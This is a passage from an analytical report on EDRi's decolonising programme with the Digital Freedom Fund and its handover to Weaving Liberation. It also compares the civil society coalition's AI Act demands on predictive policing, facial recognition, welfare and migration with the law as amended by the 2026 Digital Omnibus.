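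Meyer and Chander also want paid "movement doulas", named after the people who support women through pregnancy and birth, to connect community groups with digital rights organisations. A coalition of people with technical skills would train and assist grassroots groups. Outside facilitators would help organisations revise their pay, leave and decision-making, and other researchers would map the mental health support available to staff.

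Suppose a Roma association learns that the local police keep a register of Roma families. Today it might have to find a digital rights group, present the problem as a data protection case and apply for money on a foundation's terms. Under the outline, a doula would introduce it to possible allies, technicians would help it understand the register, and people from similar associations would help decide which cases get funding.

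Meyer and Chander suggest signs of progress, such as shared decision-making and pay for the extra work that members of marginalised groups do to change an organisation. But they set no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so a later evaluator would have little to measure. They also don't list uses of AI that the law should ban. The programme might change which harms EDRi investigates and whom it consults, but it adds no evidence about whether a particular police or welfare system discriminates.

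Meyer and Chander wrote the outline. Fernandez's part was limited to reviewing and editing it with two other members of EDRi's and DFF's staff and a drafting group of seven participants. A footnote describes the outline as the collective work of the participants and "not a formal position" of either organisation. It would therefore be wrong to quote its passages on capitalism or reparations as her views. As director, she did endorse the programme as a whole, and in her departure letter she called it "visionary and transformative" and counted it among EDRi's achievements.

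### The transfer to Weaving Liberation

After a consultation, EDRi and DFF presented the finished programme, "A Vision for Digital Justice Organising in Europe", in Brussels in October 2023. DFF's *Annual Report 2023* describes this as a soft launch. The organisers also produced a "Blueprint", a guide for others who want to run a similar process.

EDRi and DFF had already decided that they should not lead the work for long, because groups with more experience of anti-colonial and anti-racist organising would do it better. A new body, Weaving Liberation, took over in 2024. DFF planned for it to have its own leadership, staff and governance but to use DFF's administration and accounts, so it is only partly independent. The Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for Weaving Liberation in March 2025, with DFF as the formal recipient (*Core support to Weaving Liberation*, 2025).

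Luminate's *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* records two further grants for Weaving Liberation's work, $268,800 in 2023 and $400,000 in 2025. Salmana Ahmed, whom DFF describes as a Luminate employee in its list of participants, was in the group that drafted the outline. Luminate's grants help the programme survive, but they are not an independent assessment of its quality.

A participant in Weaving Liberation's first retreat, held in the mountains at Sarajevo, estimated in the newsletter *Distillations/Constellations* that about 60 people attended. She valued its focus on supporting people harmed by racism, whereas most diversity work focuses on those who cause the harm. She also warned against reducing every struggle to white people against everyone else, since powerful people of all kinds exclude others.

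The clearest practical result is a grant programme. *Digital Justice Fund 2026*, a notice by the Turkish civil society centre STGM, sets out the conditions. Applicants must work mainly in Europe, have an average annual budget of at most €500,000 and employ no more than ten people. The people a group's work concerns must take part in running it, and a circle of peers helps decide who receives money. The fund pays for activities including organising, political education, litigation and community technology. Its staff limit would exclude EDRi's Brussels office, which had 20 employees in April 2026. The programme closely follows the outline's demand for redistribution, although it does not yet show what the recipients achieve.

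DFF also changed its own grant-making in 2025, when it let a group of ten people from the wider field decide which applications for pre-litigation research to fund (Avramov, Luong and colleagues, 2026, *One year of community-led grant decision making*). The idea resembles the outline's, but DFF had been reforming itself separately since at least 2021, so the programme may not have prompted the change.

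### What changed at EDRi

EDRi's members adopted a new strategy in Paris in May 2025, a month before Fernandez left. Her successor, Amber Sinha, wrote in EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it was the first to include "an explicit adoption of a cross-cutting decolonial lens". The *Network Strategy 2025 → 2030* (2025) is worded more cautiously, placing decolonial principles "among the multiple perspectives" EDRi uses to understand threats to digital rights. Fernandez used the same wording in *The EDRi network adopts its 2025-2030 Strategy* (2025). The strategy commits EDRi to addressing the systems around a technology as well as the technology, but it sets no decolonising targets and does not mention Weaving Liberation.

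EDRi's membership has changed less than its language. Its 2025 list of 68 members, affiliates and observers includes the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance and 7amleh, a Palestinian group, but not ENAR, PICUM or the European Disability Forum, all of which had staff in the design process. Alyna Smith, who took part while at PICUM, is now vice-president of EDRi's board and works for Equinox, a racial justice group. Organisations can also cooperate with EDRi without joining, as in the partnerships that its board president praised. Still, Equinox's *European Colour of Surveillance II*, an account of a conference held after the design phase began, describes space for work joining racial justice and technology as "severely lacking in Europe". Equinox had an interest in saying so because it was promoting such a space, but its judgement does not suggest that the programme had solved the problem.

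EDRi's strategy gives little sign that the programme draws effort from the network's original work, as a privacy campaigner might fear. It lists privacy and surveillance first among its areas of work, and includes encryption, data retention and spyware alongside discriminatory profiling. But the list doesn't show how staff divide their time. The interviewee who valued cross-party support for privacy identified another risk, that a network that speaks openly about colonialism may lose conservative allies on encryption, even if it works on encryption as much as before. EDRi's and DFF's accounts of the programme offer no evidence on this.

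Those accounts contain no independent evaluation either. EDRi's 2024 summary of a 2022 review of its previous strategy praises its advocacy and notes that campaigners have far fewer resources than large technology companies, but does not mention decolonising. Fernandez wrote that EDRi would evaluate the new strategy halfway through its five-year term, which would be around the end of 2027.

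## What EDRi asked of the AI Act and what the law contains

EDRi sought its bans mainly through the AI Act. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Chander recalls that in 2020, before the European Commission had published a draft, EDRi began coordinating a coalition of civil society groups to influence the law. Fernandez directed EDRi throughout the negotiations, but the demands appear in joint statements that organisations signed, and she is not among the 29 individuals who also signed the statement on migration.

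### From red lines to amendments

In 2020 the main uses of AI that EDRi wanted banned were predictive policing, biometric mass surveillance, deciding access to essential public services, and profiling people at borders. Biometric mass surveillance means scanning the faces or other bodily features of everyone in a public place, usually to identify them. EDRi and its allies ran a separate campaign against it, Reclaim Your Face, from late 2020. The campaign's formal petition, a European citizens' initiative, fell far short of the million signatures that would have obliged the Commission to respond.

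The Commission's April 2021 draft banned harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public. It did not ban predictive policing. A presentation of the draft to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, described the bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation".

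In November 2021, 114 organisations replied with *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, which EDRi had drafted with nine other groups. They wrote that AI systems "exacerbate structural imbalances of power" and that the harm often falls on the most marginalised. This is a general form of EDRi's argument about racism that attributes the harm to institutions without mentioning race. The term "racialised people" appears once, in a list that also includes women, disabled people and sex workers.

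Many of the specific demands came from arguments other than the one about racism. The signatories opposed exceptions for facial recognition on the grounds of necessity and proportionality, the usual tests for interference with privacy. Their proposed impact assessments and right to an explanation resemble duties and rights in data protection law. The argument about racism mattered most for two of the bans. Chander said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* that she prioritised predictive policing and migration because "they seek to prevent harms that would be specifically felt by racialised people".

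In 2022, EDRi joined Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, and 49 other organisations in calling for a ban on predictive policing. Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice* puts discrimination first, then the presumption of innocence, the right to a fair trial and the lack of remedies. The signatories included ENAR and a Spanish Roma foundation, but also the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe and the European Criminal Bar Association. A defence lawyer could support this ban without accepting any claim about structural racism. Fair Trials' spokesman, Griff Ferris, later co-wrote the Statewatch survey of police systems in four countries, so he already favoured a ban before he did that research.

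*The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, a December 2022 statement on migration, is closest to EDRi's original argument. EDRi drafted it with Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. They wrote that some uses of AI "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards", and that AI lie detectors reinforce "a process of racialised suspicion". They also wanted the law to treat mobile fingerprint scanners as high-risk, because officers choosing whom to check may use skin colour as a proxy for migration status. Even in this statement, much of the legal reasoning concerns the right to seek asylum and the rule against returning people to danger.

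Some people in the digital rights field did not welcome this work. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now recalled some of them claiming that "migration is not a digital rights issue".

The demands had changed by 2023, when the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text. In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, the coalition specified that the policing ban should cover predictions about individuals, groups and locations. The demand on welfare had narrowed. EDRi had wanted to keep AI out of decisions on access to essential services, whereas the 2021 statement asked only for a wider ban on social scoring. The 2023 statement mentions the use of AI in welfare as a problem but does not propose banning it. The coalition was therefore no longer asking for a specific ban on the kind of system at the centre of the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

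### Demands and law compared

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. The table compares the coalition's main demands with the Act as amended in July 2026.

| Subject | Demand | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will offend | Ban | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits; otherwise high-risk |
| Predicting where crime will occur | Ban | No ban |
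| Live facial recognition in public | Ban for all users | Banned for police, with exceptions such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Ban in public places | High-risk |
| Welfare scoring | EDRi's red line in 2020; wider social scoring ban in 2021 | High-risk, unless it amounts to banned social scoring |
| Risk profiling of migrants | Ban | High-risk |
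| Impact assessments | Every deployer of a high-risk system, with affected people involved | Public bodies and some companies; no duty to involve affected people |
| Public registration | All high-risk uses and all public-sector uses | High-risk uses by public bodies; police and migration entries are closed to the public |
| Remedies | Complaint, explanation, representation and an effective remedy | Complaint and explanation |

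Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime, but only when this is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. In 2020 EDRi had dropped the word "solely" from its own demand on public services.

The law also justifies the ban on individual risk assessments by police differently from EDRi. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban rests on the EU's power to legislate on data protection. The Act's preamble bases it on the presumption of innocence. EDRi made that argument too, but a legislator could vote for the ban without accepting EDRi's account of racism.

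Welfare offices can break the ban on social scoring if they treat people badly because of data from an unrelated context, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. The Commission's draft applied the ban only to public authorities, but the final version also covers private bodies, as the coalition had asked.

### One police force, two kinds of score

The law treats places and people differently. In the invented city from the first section, software gives a higher risk score to the district where most residents belong to a minority, and the police send more patrols there.

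The ban does not apply, because the software has not assessed any person. The Act's list of high-risk police systems also mainly covers tools that assess people, so a map based only on recorded crimes probably falls outside it. The force would then have no duty under the Act to register the map or assess its effect on rights. Data protection and discrimination law could still apply.

Suppose the force then buys a tool that ranks named residents by how likely they are to commit burglary, using their age, address, nationality and debts. The Act forbids this, however accurate the ranking is, because it assesses individuals' risk based solely on profiling. The ban can also apply if the force copies the district's score into each resident's file and uses it to predict who will offend.

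Under the AI Act, police may still use AI tools to assess people in two ways. If detectives already have verifiable facts linking a man to a particular burglary, they may use AI to support their own assessment of his involvement. They may also use a tool that predicts offending from more than a profile, but the Act classes such tools as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met at once, which sets a high threshold.

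This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect the presumption of innocence, because police who score a district aren't accusing any particular person. It fits poorly with EDRi's argument about racism, because the minority residents of a high-scoring district live with the extra patrols whether or not anyone ranks them by name, and the simulations of feedback loops concern predictions about places. But the evidence for reducing crime is also better for place-based forecasting, so a legislator weighing benefits against harms has some reason to treat it more leniently.

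### The coalition's verdict and the case for conditions

In April 2024 the coalition published its assessment, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*. It called the partial bans an important signal but argued that their loopholes could legitimise the practices they still allow. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but lets police and migration authorities use it. The coalition also criticised the Act for exempting systems used solely for national security and for letting European companies export systems that are banned in the EU.

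EDRi's strongest criticism is of the secrecy around high-risk systems used by police and migration authorities. These authorities register their systems in a restricted part of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see under Article 49(4). Journalists and residents may therefore never learn that a police force uses a particular tool. EDRi had argued that people cannot contest a system they cannot see, and the Act leaves that problem in place in the fields where EDRi thought it most serious.

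The coalition concluded that none of the bans meaningfully applied to migration. It objected that even the high-risk list omitted migration forecasts. The European Commission later confirmed in guidance that a system predicting migration flows from aggregate data does not fall under the high-risk category for risk assessments, because its output does not concern identifiable people. Large EU migration databases such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until 2030 to comply.

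Two of the coalition's criticisms need qualifying. It warned that providers could decide for themselves that a listed system was not high-risk, but Article 6(3) does not allow this if the system profiles people, as most of the police and welfare scoring that EDRi opposed does. The Act also lets "any natural or legal person", which can include an association, complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the law, although the coalition said that public interest groups could not lodge complaints. But a complaint does not guarantee an investigation, and the Act gives affected people no general right to have a group represent them.

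Police forces lobbied for looser rules. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* reports that European police chiefs publicly asked for exemptions in May 2022, while a group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board worked on the text behind the scenes. The board claimed in one document that this work "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including on facial recognition and exceptions for law enforcement. Statewatch also says the French government played a key role in weakening safeguards.

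Protecting victims is a better reason than police convenience for allowing predictive tools under conditions instead of banning them. The European Commission's guidance on law enforcement discusses tools that assess the risk of repeated domestic violence, for instance when an authority decides whether to issue a restraining order. The Commission treats these tools as high-risk because they profile people. The ban that the coalition proposed in 2021 covered all "predictions, profiles or risk assessments" for predicting crimes, and would apparently have prohibited them. Someone who accepts EDRi's objection to patrolling a minority district might still want a court to know that a violent man is likely to attack his partner again.

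Chander would answer that conditions cannot help when the task itself is unjust. She told the European AI & Society Fund that a predictive policing system that worked perfectly would only be a more efficient instrument of discrimination and control. This argument is persuasive for a tool that directs checks at a minority, but less so for one that protects a particular victim. The coalition does not distinguish between the two in its statements.

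### Guidelines, delay and the Digital Omnibus

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The guidelines keep the narrow reading of the ban on crime prediction. Regulators could impose penalties from August 2025, but about a year after the guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced any action under the bans.

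On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it presented as simplification. EDRi opposed it and put up billboards across Brussels that day. In March 2026 the Parliament backed its own version of the AI part by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU adopted the AI part in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

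The main change delays most duties for high-risk systems in policing, welfare and migration, including deployers' duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. These are real obstacles, but the delay means that the conditions EDRi's opponents preferred to bans do not yet apply.

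Many public bodies will have even longer, because systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. That date is unchanged, but more systems will qualify for it because the duties now start later. A welfare office that begins scoring claimants in November 2027 would have had to comply at once under the old timetable, but can now wait almost three years. Copies of the same unchanged model that an authority buys later also qualify.

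The Omnibus also changes the impact assessment that the coalition had fought for, by letting deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment. This may not protect people from discrimination. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a research ethics note prepared for the Commission, which found that in existing data protection assessments "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited".

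The Commission had proposed that providers should no longer have to register a listed system if they consider it not to be high-risk. The final law keeps the registration duty but reduces the information providers must submit.

Another change could help auditors. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Under the new Article 4a, deployers and the providers of other systems may also do so if it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article specifically mentions systems whose "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. This partly addresses the conflict between auditing for racial bias and limiting the collection of racial data, but it does not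 require deployers, such as police forces, to look for bias.

The EU also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban depends on what providers and users intended or failed to prevent. The Commission's review of the bans earlier that year, summarised in the Portuguese government notice *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), had identified a possible gap only for such images. The addition shows that lawmakers can ban more uses of AI quickly when they agree on the harm. They did not change the provision on crime prediction.

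Much now depends on national equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) advises these bodies on how to use the Act. The Council of Europe published the guidelines, but they are not binding and do not state its official position. Shrishak and Pénicaud single out policing, migration and welfare among the fields with significant risks of discrimination. They warn that authorities may claim their automated systems are not AI, and urge equality bodies to reject readings of the term that depend on a particular technique. That advice matters because many of the police tools found in the Statewatch survey used conventional statistics.

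The Omnibus has since changed the Act so that equality bodies request information from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can still use any powers that other laws give them to ask a police force or welfare office directly.

### How much of this was EDRi's doing

The coalition claims to have persuaded lawmakers to require impact assessments and to make deployers register their systems. The sequence of events supports the claim, since the Commission's draft contained neither duty, the coalition asked for both in November 2021, and both are in the Act. A ban on some crime prediction also appeared only after the coalition had called for one. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a broader version of the ban, which covered groups and did not contain the word "solely". Alyna Smith, then at PICUM, said that the Parliament's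 position on migration reflected many of the coalition's demands.

But the order of events does not prove that one group caused the result, and others wanted similar things. The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on facial recognition in public places in June 2021, five months before the coalition's statement. Jakubowska, who worked on biometric surveillance at EDRi, credits its network with shifting the debate, but acknowledges earlier anti-surveillance and anti-racism activists. Like the police officers' claim to have changed the Council's position, hers is a lobby's account of its own success. EDRi says in its annual report for 2025 that the Commission's guidelines on the bans incorporated its recommendations, but the report's published summary does not identify them.

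EDRi's contribution is also hard to separate from its partners'. In its assessment, the coalition thanks Chander for leading the group for three years, and by then she was at Equinox. EDRi can reasonably claim to have organised the groups and kept the demand for bans before the Parliament. Fernandez can claim credit for directing EDRi in this work, although the statements do not show what she contributed to the wording.

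Allies seem to have helped the coalition. It won partial bans on facial recognition and crime prediction, where data protection authorities or criminal lawyers made similar demands for their own reasons. It won none of the bans it had proposed specifically for migration, where it relied most on the argument about racism and faced governments determined to control their borders.
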